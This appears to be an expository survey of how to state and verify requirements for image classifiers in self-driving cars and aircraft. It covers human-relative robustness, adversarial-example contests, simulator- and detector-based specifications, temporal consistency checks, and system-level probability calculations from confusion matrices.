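Hu and colleagues' first requirement, correctness-preservation, is that a model $F$ must be right at least as often on altered images within the tolerated range as on the originals. If $y$ is the correct label for $x$,

$$P\big(F(x') = y \mid \Delta_v(x, x') \le t_c\big) \ge P\big(F(x) = y\big).$$

Their second, prediction-preservation, needs no answer key. It compares the model's answers before and after the change:

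$$P\big(F(x') = F(x) \mid \Delta_v(x, x') \le t_p\big) \ge P\big(F(x') = F(x) \mid \Delta_v(x, x') \le \varepsilon\big).$$

The right-hand side is the share of answers that stay the same after the smallest changes to an image. It is the baseline because even a good model changes a few answers after a tiny alteration, so requiring 100% would be too strict.

Both requirements are about averages over many images, whereas local robustness covers every possible change around one image. A model can therefore meet correctness-preservation while failing on particular altered images of cars, as long as it gains as many correct answers on other images. The requirements are also only a partial specification, because a model that answers "car" to every image meets both.

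### What counts as passing

To check a model, Hu and colleagues draw batches of test images, alter them at random within the tolerated range and measure the gap between the model's accuracy on the originals and on the altered images. The requirement holds if the true gap is zero or negative. For ResNet50 and Gaussian noise, the mean gap was 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.0061. The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

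$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 \approx 0.0145.$$

This is above zero, so the test doesn't show that ResNet50 meets the requirement. It doesn't show a violation either, because the lower end, $0.0045 - 0.0100 = -0.0055$, is not above zero. The result is compatible with the model losing more than a percentage point to the noise or losing nothing.

The test's result depends heavily on how it measures uncertainty. The 0.0061 comes from the spread between batches of 50 images. The mean of all 200 batches should be more precise, though how much more depends on how many different images they contain. A more precise test might well have found a violation. To pass with the wide margin, a model would have to do a full percentage point better on noisy images than on clean ones. ResNet50 already gets 99.5% of the clean ones right, so it has almost no room to improve.

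People might fail this test as well. Their range extends until someone detects a drop in their accuracy, while a model has to demonstrate that its accuracy hasn't dropped at all. Suppose people get 95% of the originals right and there are 250 answers at some level of visual change. A test at the 5% level would then miss any drop smaller than about

$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{250}} \approx 2.3 \text{ points},$$

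which is five times the size of ResNet50's gap. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same allowance.

None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested met any of the requirements with 95% confidence. This result means little for the ImageNet models, because most of their estimated gaps were below half a percentage point, and several models had slightly negative gaps for prediction-preservation. The failures on CIFAR-10 are more convincing. When the contrast changed, one model trained for robustness lost 8 points of accuracy, and the share of its answers that stayed the same was about 10 points lower than under minimal changes.

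### A larger study

In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the experiment to 7,718 people, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories. They dropped the cut-off and averaged accuracy over the whole scale from 0 to 1. This avoids having to decide where people's accuracy begins to fall, but also gives weight to images that people can't recognise.

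None of the 21 models matched people's accuracy over the whole scale for any of the changes, and the gaps were largest for blur. Three models beat people at the heaviest levels of Gaussian noise, where $\Delta_v$ exceeds 0.85, and gave more consistent answers than people at every level. Different kinds of noise affected people almost equally, while models handled some kinds better than others.

Part of the gap between networks and people is easy to close. Under median blur, a standard ResNet-50 averaged 53%, while Shen and colleagues' figures imply about 84% for people. Further training on about 12,000 images raised the network to 69%. The newest models in the study date from 2023, so the remaining gap may be smaller now.

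Neither study covers every change that people tolerate. VIF works for changes such as noise, blur and brightness, but not for rotating an object or hiding half of it.

### Birds and bicycles

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest that needs no original image and no measure of change. A classifier receives a picture and answers "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains, meaning that it declines to answer. If human judges all say that a picture clearly shows a bird and the classifier answers "bicycle", it has made a confident mistake, and a single one is enough to defeat it. In symbols, for every image $x$ that all the judges give the label $y$,

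$$F(x) \in \{y, \text{abstain}\}.$$

A classifier that always abstained would satisfy this, so the rules add a second condition. On a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures, the classifier may abstain on at most 20% and must get the rest right.

The first condition applies to all possible images, without any assumption about where they come from. Attackers could photograph birds, edit pictures or generate new ones, and they could study the classifier's code and parameters while doing so. By comparison, tests that alter known images slightly cover almost nothing. Brown and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the share of all possible images that lie within a maximum change of 16 levels of one of about 40,000 ImageNet test images. For images of 229 by 229 single-valued pixels, their formula gives

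$$40{,}152 \times \left(\frac{32}{256}\right)^{229^2} \approx 10^{-47{,}354},$$

although the paper prints a much larger figure. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since nearly all possible images are meaningless noise that no judge would call a bird.

One picture can show that a classifier fails the first condition, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it meets it. A mathematical proof would need a formula for which images people call birds, and no such formula exists. The organisers therefore planned to award the main prize to the first classifier that survived attacks for 90 days. Survival would have been good evidence only if many skilled attackers had tried.

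The contest also kept the task simple by leaving out difficult pictures. At least three judges had to be certain of their answers. The bird or bicycle had to fill at least half the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and toys and drawings didn't count. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) gives a bird riding a bicycle as an example of an ambiguous picture. These rules avoid most disputes about categories, but they would also leave out a picture of a pedestrian half hidden by a parked car.

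The abstention rule again relies on a test set. A classifier could abstain on every unusual picture and still win if it answered enough of the ordinary ones. The contest therefore defines safety for all images but measures usefulness only on pictures like those in the private set.

### What became of the contest

Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. The scores below come from the project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. They cover only the 80% of pictures on which each classifier was most confident.

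| Classifier | Date | Shifts and rotations | Maximum-change attack | Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three classifiers scored 100% on unaltered pictures. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the last entry and preparing to launch the full contest. That contest apparently never began. Records kept by Ecosyste.ms and, as of December 2025, Good First Issue show no changes to the code since September 2020.

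The perfect score is weak evidence that a defence meets the contest's actual requirement. Brown and colleagues had warned that defences could beat the warm-up without solving the problem, and they gave an example a few lines long. It adds random noise to the image and rounds the classifier's confidence to 0 or 1, which stops two of the three attacks from working. An attacker who knew about this defence could work around it.

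In Hu and colleagues' correctness-preservation, people determine how much change a model must tolerate, but the answer key still determines which answers are right. In the contest, people determine the answers too, so it matters more who the judges are.

### Whose perception, and for how long?

People see worse when they are rushed. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures to fool ten neural networks at once and showed them to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. The alterations changed pixels by up to 40 levels, enough for people to notice. In one test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane. They chose the answer that the alteration was designed to suggest more often than chance.

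The alterations also made people less accurate when the correct answer was available. Turning the same alterations upside down before adding them reduced accuracy less, so poorer image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. At a glance, one altered image of a spider often looked like a snake. With unlimited time, people generally saw the original object.

The human-tolerated range therefore depends on the exposure time. Hu and colleagues used 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with machines fair. Longer viewing would probably widen the range and make the requirements stricter. For safety, a range based on a brief glance is better treated as the minimum a classifier should handle, because a driver can look at a shape in the fog for a second or two, and a car's camera takes many frames in that time.

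Human judgments also depend on expertise. Elsayed and colleagues merged ImageNet's detailed classes into six familiar ones, such as "dog" and "snake", because typical people may not recognise a Chesapeake Bay retriever. On harder classes, even unanimous judges can be wrong. Three people who have never picked mushrooms could all mistake a gyromitra, also known as the false morel, for an edible morel. If the contest's rule applied to mushrooms, a classifier that correctly named the gyromitra would then be marked as making a "confident mistake". Expert judges would help, but even an expert may be unable to identify some specimens from a picture without a microscope or a laboratory test.

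Judges can also disagree because of their culture. An American and a Briton, for example, may disagree about whether a ball is a football. Large experiments on recognition tend to avoid this problem instead of measuring it. For their 2025 comparison of people and models in *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues removed every picture that required specific cultural knowledge and recruited only students from one university.

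Elsayed and colleagues point out that a program can disagree with people without making a mistake. Someone with a fraction of a second to decide whether a number is prime will often be wrong, and a program should still give the correct answer. The same holds for images whenever a more reliable method than looking can establish what they show.

### Where people and models go wrong

Recent comparisons show that models often fail on different images than people do. If they failed on the same ones, human perception would be a natural limit on what to expect of models. Li and colleagues tested 19 people in 11,400 laboratory trials on pictures with six artificial distortions, such as being rebuilt from tiny tiles or covered with stickers or geometric shapes. People had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and chose among 16 categories.

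On three of the distortions, the best models did about as well as the best person, though people did better at the strongest level of one of them. On the other three, including stickers and shapes, the best models did far better. Studies from a few years earlier had found that people did much better than models on distorted images. These figures compare the best model with the best person for each distortion, so they do not show that any single model beats people at everything.

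Li and colleagues also measured error consistency, which shows whether two observers go wrong on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If $o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $e$ is the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}.$$

Suppose a person and a model each get 80% right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the images and both wrong on 4%, so $e$ is 68%. If they match on 80% of the images, $\kappa$ is $0.12/0.32$, or about 0.38. Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 between people and models.

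*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people and models classified distorted pictures. It groups the distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. People's errors were more like other people's than like any model's. Among the models, those trained on both images and text made errors most like people's overall.

The ranking of the other models depended on difficulty. Convolutional networks, which process an image starting from small neighbourhoods, made more human-like errors than vision transformers under mild distortion but less human-like errors under severe distortion. A single score for how "human-like" a model is would not show this reversal. The details are uncertain because there were only four people per condition.

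These results support using people as a minimum standard. If most people can recognise an altered picture, it still contains the information a model needs to recognise it. People's steady accuracy on ImageNetV2 also suggests that such a standard is achievable for ordinary photographs. When people fail to recognise a picture, that is much weaker evidence that the information is missing. Li and colleagues trained one model further on pictures with their distortions, and its accuracy on pictures covered with stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%. They think it probably learned cues people don't use, some of which could be shortcuts.

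Different errors can also help a person catch a model's mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of images and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1%. If they make the same errors, both are wrong on 10%, and the person catches none of the model's mistakes. Requiring a model to fail like a person would therefore remove the benefit of having a person check its work.

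## Can requirements be stated in terms of what the scene contains?

Traffic rules refer to pedestrians, lanes and stop signs, not pixels. The rule "If a pedestrian is in the lane, brake" is easy to state about a scene, meaning the objects in front of the camera and where they are. To check a network against this rule, engineers need a way to link scenes to images. A simulator can render an image from a description of a scene, and a learned detector can produce a description of the scene from an existing image.

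### Simulators

Carmakers already use simulated images to train and test their networks. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues (2020), in *CAMUS*, propose making the simulator part of the specification. Let $s$ be the simulator's settings for one scene, such as the weather and the positions of pedestrians, and let $S$ contain every scene it can draw. If $g(s)$ is the resulting image and $f$ is a network that turns images into driving commands, the rule becomes

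$$\text{for every } s \in S: \quad \text{pedestrian in lane}(s) \implies f(g(s)) = \text{brake}.$$

Other rules have the form $\Phi(s, f(g(s)))$, where $\Phi$ is any requirement that relates the scene to the network's output. The left side of the braking rule is easy to evaluate because the simulator's settings include the pedestrians' positions. Nobody has to describe a pedestrian in pixels, so the grounding problem does not arise within the simulated world. The rule also covers every image the simulator can draw.

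Girard-Satabin and colleagues also suggest dividing the network into a perception part $p$, which recovers the settings from the image, and a reasoning part, which chooses a command. The perception part would have to satisfy

$$\|s - p(g(s))\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \in S.$$

Engineers could prove this once and then check only the reasoning part against each country's traffic rules. But if two scenes produce the same image, $p$ gives the same answer for both, so it can meet the requirement only if the scenes differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Adding a pedestrian completely hidden behind a lorry changes the scene but not the image. The requirement therefore has to leave out anything hidden from the camera.

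The team tried the method on a toy problem with black-and-white images of up to 7 by 7 pixels. Each white pixel was an obstacle, and the network had to answer "change direction" if the bottom half contained an obstacle. The team translated the network into a logical formula and used general-purpose solvers to search for an obstacle that the network missed. One solver, z3, proved that it missed none. The proof took 0.04 seconds for 3-by-3 images and 434 seconds for 7-by-7 images. Three other solvers ran out of time after an hour on the 7-by-7 images.

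The paper counts 19,650 possible 7-by-7 images with at most three obstacles, and a program could easily test them one by one. The proof apparently covers all $2^{49}$ images, or about 563 trillion, because it requires only that each pixel be black or white. A bigger weakness is that an obstacle in this problem is simply a white pixel, so no simulator was needed to define it. Girard-Satabin and colleagues left including a realistic simulator in a proof for future work.

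*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes progress on that job with a program that takes a continuous range of camera positions and calculates the lowest and highest colour values each pixel could have at any of them. In one example, the camera slides 10 centimetres sideways in front of a Lego bulldozer. The scenes consist of up to 750,000 coloured, partly transparent blobs, which software can learn from photographs. An earlier method worked only for scenes made of triangles and couldn't handle a rotating camera.

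Verification software could then propagate these ranges through a network, as it does for local robustness. But giving each pixel its own range also allows images that no camera position would produce, so a proof can fail even if the network classifies every real view correctly.

Proofs are more practical when the object has a known shape. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) describes how to build a network that estimates a camera's position and orientation from an image, with a certified limit on its error, the same kind of guarantee as the one for $p$. The designer has to supply the object's geometry, which an engineer could do for a stop sign but not for a whippet, because whippets have no standard geometry. One version of the method also assumes that nothing else is in view. *Perception with Guarantees* (2026) covers all six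 dimensions of position and orientation, but notes that such guarantees from an image alone are still largely unexplored.

Simulators can also find errors without proving anything. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), a program rotates 3D models of objects, such as a school bus, to find poses that an ImageNet classifier gets wrong.

### Learned detectors

Engineers without a simulator can train a detector to recognise when a rule applies. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020) for an Audi network that calculates where the car should go next from images of the road. They wanted to prove that its output would never steer the car far left when the road bends strongly to the right.

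Their detector $h$ doesn't look at the image. It reads the values $n$ of neurons near the end of the Audi network and answers 1 if it finds a right bend. The steering output $o(n)$ depends on the same values, so the verification software can ignore the millions of neurons before them. It searches a region $R$ for values with

$$h(n) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad o(n) = \text{far left}.$$

If there are none, the rule holds throughout $R$. The team set the limits of $R$ from the values they recorded on training images, which came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway. The proof doesn't apply outside $R$, so a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when the values leave $R$.

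The team proved the rule about steering far left under these conditions. They could not prove that the network never suggests going straight when the road bends right, and they suspect that the cause is a flaw in the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the detectors did little better than random guessing. The neurons near the end of the network probably carry little information about other lanes, because choosing a path doesn't require it.

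Cheng and colleagues also consider detector errors. Let $\gamma$ be the share of all images in which the detector misses a right bend. They describe the result as a guarantee with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided that the network was safe on the training images the detector missed. Suppose 10% of images show a right bend and the detector misses one in 20 of them. Then $\gamma$ is 0.5% and the stated probability is 99.5%, but the guarantee leaves out 5% of the images with right bends, the only images the rule applies to.

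### Statements about concepts

A separate detector for every condition is a lot of work. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, use CLIP instead, because it can compare an image with any phrase. They wanted to check whether a classifier gives its answers for sensible reasons. A typical statement is

$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \implies \text{wheels} > \text{ears}.$$

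It means that whenever the classifier answers "truck", the image must match the idea of wheels better than the idea of ears.

The classifier was a ResNet18 trained on RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. People had marked which of 18 attributes, such as "metallic" or "hairy", each picture shows. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and 12 irrelevant ones, which gives 72 statements, one for each pair of a relevant and an irrelevant attribute. The ten classes together have 522 statements.

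To check a statement, the team had to connect ResNet18 to CLIP. ResNet18 turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, $w$, and its last layer chooses a class from them. CLIP also turns images and captions into lists of 512 numbers, and it gives similar lists to an image and a caption that fit together. The team learned a matrix $M$ and a vector $d$ that convert ResNet18's list into an approximation of CLIP's. If $q_{\text{wheels}}$ is the average of CLIP's lists for several captions about wheels, then "wheels > ears" means

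$$\cos(Mw + d,\; q_{\text{wheels}}) > \cos(Mw + d,\; q_{\text{ears}}),$$

where the cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The length of $Mw + d$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves a linear inequality in $w$. The last layer of ResNet18 is linear too. A solver can therefore search for a $w$ that gets the answer "truck" but violates the inequality, and it needs only a few seconds per statement.

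The proofs succeeded only in small regions. The team drew a box around the values of $w$ for all the images that ResNet18 classified as trucks, then one for only the correctly classified images, and then 11 smaller boxes based on activation patterns. The violations shrank as the boxes did. All the statements held in two of the smaller boxes, but each of those contained a single point, so the proof did not cover any other image.

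Large boxes are a problem because they contain values that no image produces. If one truck gives the values $(0, 1)$ and another gives $(1, 0)$, a box around both also contains $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to such values. Individual test images did much better than the boxes. Images of trucks nearly always satisfied the statements about trucks, except for the statements about text.

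Even a complete proof would leave two gaps. The conversion from ResNet18 to CLIP reproduces only about 79% of the variation in CLIP's numbers. In one case, CLIP classified a plane correctly from the image itself, but as a ship from ResNet18's converted numbers. The statement is also weak, because an image can match wheels better than ears without showing any wheels. A classifier that recognises trucks by the road could well satisfy it, since captions of road scenes mention wheels more often than ears.

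### Consistency over time

In 2018 an Uber test vehicle hit a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her, but its software kept changing its classification of her and so couldn't predict her path. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) cites the accident as a reason to check perception across frames as well as within each one. The paper's language, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, describes detected objects, their positions and how both change over time.

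One of their requirements is that an object must keep its class once it has one. A slightly simplified version is

$$\Box\, \forall i@x.\ \Big( C(i) > 0 \implies \Box\, \forall j.\ \big( (\mathcal{F} > x \wedge j = i) \implies C(j) = C(i) \big) \Big).$$

The box symbol means "in this frame and every later one". The expression $i@x$ picks an object $i$ and stores the current frame number as $x$, while $\mathcal{F}$ is the number of the frame being examined. $C(i)$ is the object's class, or 0 if it has none yet. The formula means that if an object has a class now, it must have the same class in every later frame where it appears.

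The team applied this to six frames from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car. A detector had classified the objects, and the team had numbered them by hand. These are the results for object 2.

| Frame | Time | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 s | cyclist | 0.75 | 479 to 690 |
| 1 | 0.04 s | cyclist | 0.57 | 493 to 699 |
| 2 | 0.08 s | pedestrian | 0.65 | 511 to 724 |
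| 3 | 0.12 s | cyclist | 0.59 | 493 to 705 |
| 4 | 0.16 s | pedestrian | 0.80 | 551 to 658 |
| 5 | 0.20 s | cyclist | 0.62 | 506 to 695 |

The object breaks the rule in frame 2. A program can detect this without the correct labels, because a person can't get off a bicycle in 0.04 seconds. But like other consistency checks, this one doesn't show which answer is wrong.

Frame 4 contains a different kind of error. The box is suddenly half as wide and almost coincides with the box of a pedestrian, object 3, in the previous frame. The tracker has probably given the number 2 to a different object. The logic relies on every object keeping its number, so a numbering mistake looks like a change of class. Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge the tracking errors and show how to match objects by overlapping boxes instead, which makes the formulas longer. They also suggest a looser rule that requires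 the right class in only four frames out of five.

The same method can check the labels used to score models. Under another formula, an object that suddenly disappears far from the edge of the picture must have something else in front of it. When the team used this formula to check the "largely occluded" labels people had given objects in KITTI, they found inconsistencies in 17 of 21 video sequences.

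Some requirements can't avoid the need for an answer key. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, write one for a self-parking car:

$$\forall y.\ \big( \text{pedestrian}(y) \wedge \text{distance}(y) \le X \big) \implies \exists z.\ \big( \text{detected as pedestrian}(z) \wedge |z - y| \le \varepsilon \big).$$

Here $y$ is a real object, $z$ is an object in the detector's output and $|z - y|$ is the distance between their positions. This requirement is much closer to what people want than consistency is, but to check it, someone has to know where the real pedestrians are. A second formula allows the detector to miss at most one frame out of a set number of frames.

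### How good does the link have to be?

A proof about scenes is only as good as the simulator or detector it relies on. Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept that their simulated images have to look realistic and cover enough situations, but their proofs would cover every combination of the simulator's settings, including ones that no tester would think of. They mention a crash in which a partly self-driving car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. A simulator with settings for the truck's colour and the sky's brightness would include that case, but not a mattress on the road unless someone had modelled one.

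With detectors, the objection can be put in numbers. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose rules such as

$$\text{if } g(x) = \text{yes, then } f(x) = \text{decelerate},$$

where $g$ is now a separate network that recognises stop signs and $f$ controls the car. If software proves this for every image, $f$ can fail to slow down only for stop signs that $g$ misses. Suppose $g$ misses 2% of real stop signs. The proof then guarantees that $f$ fails at no more than 2% of them. But measuring the 2% takes labelled images of stop signs, and engineers could use the same images to measure $f$'s failure rate directly.

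The proof is more useful if many carmakers share one detector. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. A regulator could then test one detector very thoroughly, and each carmaker would have to prove only that its own network agrees with the detector.

Xie and colleagues also want the detector to learn from different data than the network it checks, preferably with a different design, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Cheng's detector lacks this independence because it reads the Audi network's neurons. If the earlier layers represent a bend as a straight road, the detector will probably miss the bend too, and the rule will not apply.

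The rule also requires $f$ to slow down for every image that $g$ classifies as a stop sign, including patterns of noise. A better network could fail the proof because it doesn't repeat $g$'s mistakes. Xie and colleagues suggest using another network to restrict the check to realistic images, but that network will make mistakes too.

An imperfect link does less harm when the aim is to find errors than when it is to prove a network safe. If a solver or monitor reports a violation, a person can look at the image and decide whether the network was really wrong, so a mistaken report wastes only some time. A mistaken proof may put an unsafe network on the road.

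### Newer vision-language models

Recent work with vision-language models relies less on proofs about the link and more on checking individual images. In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) used CLIP to investigate the errors of the ResNet18 from Mangal's experiment. CLIP correctly classified 145 of the 163 test images that ResNet18 got wrong. They attributed 61 of these 145 errors to the part of the network that describes the image and 84 to the last layer, which chooses the class.

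CLIP classified 98.8% of the test images correctly and ResNet18 96.7%, but Hu and colleagues say CLIP needs too much computation to serve as the classifier in use. An alarm whenever the two models disagreed would have caught at least those 145 errors, with only about 40 false alarms on some 5,000 images.

The paper's monitor that needs less compute makes 324 comparisons, such as "wheels > ears", from ResNet18's converted numbers, without running CLIP on new images. It flags an image if the results look more like those for past errors than those for past correct answers. Overall, it caught 16.3% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the correct answers. At ResNet18's error rate, about nine in ten of its alarms would be false. The paper also reports that it caught between 50% and 100% of the errors in each class. Since 16.3% can't be an average of those, the figures must come from different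 calculations. They are also imprecise because the test included only about 40 errors. The monitor did better on a mixture of adversarial attacks, catching 63% of the altered images and wrongly flagging 15% of the originals.

Mangal's and Hu's experiments both used CLIP, a 2021 model, so they are weak evidence about what current models could do. A newer model might recognise concepts more reliably. But Mangal's fast proofs depend on how CLIP compares images and captions, so they would be hard to adapt to models that answer in sentences.

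Language models can help write the rules instead. In *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026), a model generates a report with findings and a diagnosis from a medical image. GPT-5.2 drafted logical rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them. Software translates the findings into logic, and a solver checks whether the diagnosis follows from the findings and the rules. This can catch a diagnosis that the findings don't support, but not a finding that the model invented. Asadi and colleagues found that multimodal models sometimes describe images they have never received, so this gap is serious.

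*Think-Verify-Revise* (2026) addresses this gap with two networks that work independently, much as Xie and colleagues recommend. A vision-language model writes a logical rule, and an image network tests the rule against the picture. But someone still has to measure how often the image network is wrong.

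## Can the requirement come from the system that uses the classifier?

A carmaker needs a pedestrian detector only so that its car doesn't hit anyone. That requirement is much easier to write down than a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels, and because a collision is a physical event, an investigator can establish afterwards whether it happened. This is why Seshia and colleagues suggested specifying the whole system around a network. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that it is hard to say which pixels make up a lane, but fairly obvious that a car should stay in one.

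The network then only has to be good enough for the system to meet its requirement, which changes how much each error matters. A car that mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian still brakes. A detector that misses someone in one frame and finds them in the next may do no harm, because the scene changes little in a fraction of a second.

Engineers have two main ways to work out how good the network must be. They can calculate the chance that the system meets its requirement, given how often the network makes each kind of error. Or they can prove that the system is safe while the network's errors stay within a bound, and then test whether they do.

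### From a confusion matrix to a chance of stopping

A confusion matrix records how often a classifier mistakes each class for each other class. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use one to calculate whether a car will stop for a pedestrian. This is their illustrative matrix.

| Classifier's answer | Pedestrian present | Other object present | Nothing present |
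|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The road is a row of 65 cells. If a pedestrian is waiting beside cell 57, the car must stop in cell 56, and otherwise it must not stop. In each time step, the car moves forward by as many cells as its speed, classifies the scene again and changes its speed by at most one. If it classifies the scene as "pedestrian", it follows a plan for stopping in cell 56. If the result is "object", it slows down to speed 1, and if the result is "nothing", it speeds up.

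The matrix and these driving rules together give the probability of every change of speed. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Software can then add up the probabilities of all the journeys that satisfy the requirement.

One case is simple enough to do by hand. A car that starts in cell 1 at its top speed of 10 has to slow down in every step, because $10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$ cells takes it exactly to cell 56. In the first nine steps "object" works as well as "pedestrian", since both slow the car. In the tenth, only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The chance of stopping is therefore

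$$\left(\frac{12}{15}\right)^9 \times \frac{10}{15} \approx 0.09.$$

How good the classifier has to be depends on how fast the car goes. The classifier recognises a pedestrian 67% of the time, but the car stops only 9% of the time. With a top speed of 1, the car would need only one correct answer, in cell 55, and would stop 67% of the time.

Making the classifier more likely to answer "pedestrian" helps the car stop for people, but it also makes the car stop for litter bins. The requirement forbids both failing to stop for a person and stopping for a bin, so Badithela and colleagues conclude that engineers can't satisfy it just by maximising recall.

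### A real detector, and the calculation in reverse

Badithela's thesis chapter *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements* applies the method to PointPillars, a detector that uses laser scans instead of photographs. On nuScenes, a dataset of street scenes, PointPillars found 63% of pedestrians. But a car can correctly stop for a group even if its detector misses some of the people in it, so the chapter also measures how often the detector detects that at least one pedestrian is present.

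Within 10 metres, the detector found 64% of individual pedestrians. When pedestrians were the only objects in that range, it detected at least one of them 72% of the time. This second score is too high because finding a person behind the car counts even if the detector misses one in front. Scoring patches of road about as wide as a car separately lowers the figure to 65%. The resulting chances of meeting the requirement are far below the 99.9999% or more that such systems often need.

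The calculation also works in reverse, and then it gives a requirement for the detector. In one example, a car at distance $d$ from the crossing must behave correctly towards a pedestrian with probability at least $0.99(1 - 0.1d)$. The chapter estimates that a detector with recall $r$ achieves at least $1.58r - 0.622$. It is therefore enough that

$$1.58r - 0.622 \ge 0.99(1 - 0.1d), \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad r \ge 1.02 - 0.063d.$$

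At a distance of 1 the detector needs a recall of about 96%, and at 5 it needs 71%. An engineer can test these figures, which come from a rule about the car's behaviour. They are only an illustration, because at a distance of 5 the rule requires the car to behave correctly just half the time.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Boeing's experimental TaxiNet network uses a picture from an aircraft's camera to estimate how far the aircraft is from the taxiway's centre line and which way it is heading. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues checked two requirements: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and must not turn more than 35 degrees from it. They divided positions into five zones and headings into three, and tested the network on 11,108 images. It got 62% of the positions and 70% of the headings right.

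| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

Their published model makes it possible to follow one accident step by step. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight. The network reads the position correctly (84.2%) but reads the heading as left (30.4%), so the controller turns the aircraft right. It is now to the right of the line and pointing right. If the network reads this as centred (33.9%) and pointing left (10.7%), the controller turns right again, which the model counts as exceeding 35 degrees. The chance of this sequence is

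$$0.842 \times 0.304 \times 0.339 \times 0.107 \approx 0.9\%.$$

Other sequences bring the total after two pictures to about 1%. That would be alarming for a real aircraft, but a model with only three headings is too coarse to estimate the actual risk.

The team also added a check on the network's neurons that rejects images the network is likely to misclassify. If an image fails, the aircraft takes another, and it stops retrying after too many failures. The check passed 82% of the images. Among those, accuracy on headings rose to 76%, and the calculated risk of breaking either requirement fell.

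The 0% in the table means that the network classified none of 2,101 left headings as right, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 0.14%. When Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, they left out errors that had never occurred in their data.

### When errors come together

These calculations multiply probabilities, which assumes that an error in one picture doesn't make an error in the next more likely. But consecutive pictures from a moving camera look much alike, so a network that misses a person in one picture will often miss them in the next.

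Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, and the car hits the person only if the detector misses them in five frames in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of five misses in a row is $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. If the errors are fully correlated, the detector either sees the person in all five frames or in none, and the chance is one in ten. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

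Most real cases lie somewhere between. Suppose one pedestrian in 20 wears dark clothes at night, and the detector misses these people in 90% of frames and everyone else in 5.8%. The average is still 10%, but the chance of five misses in a row is

$$0.05 \times 0.9^5 + 0.95 \times 0.058^5 \approx 3\%.$$

That is about 3,000 times the figure for independent errors, and nearly all of the risk falls on the people in dark clothes.

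Correlation between the classifier's answers can also improve a system's results. The car at speed 10 needs a suitable answer in all ten steps, so it stops only 9% of the time if the answers are independent. If the classifier gave the same answer in every step, the car would stop whenever that answer was "pedestrian", or 67% of the time. Assuming independence is therefore pessimistic when every answer has to be good, although it is optimistic when one correct answer is enough.

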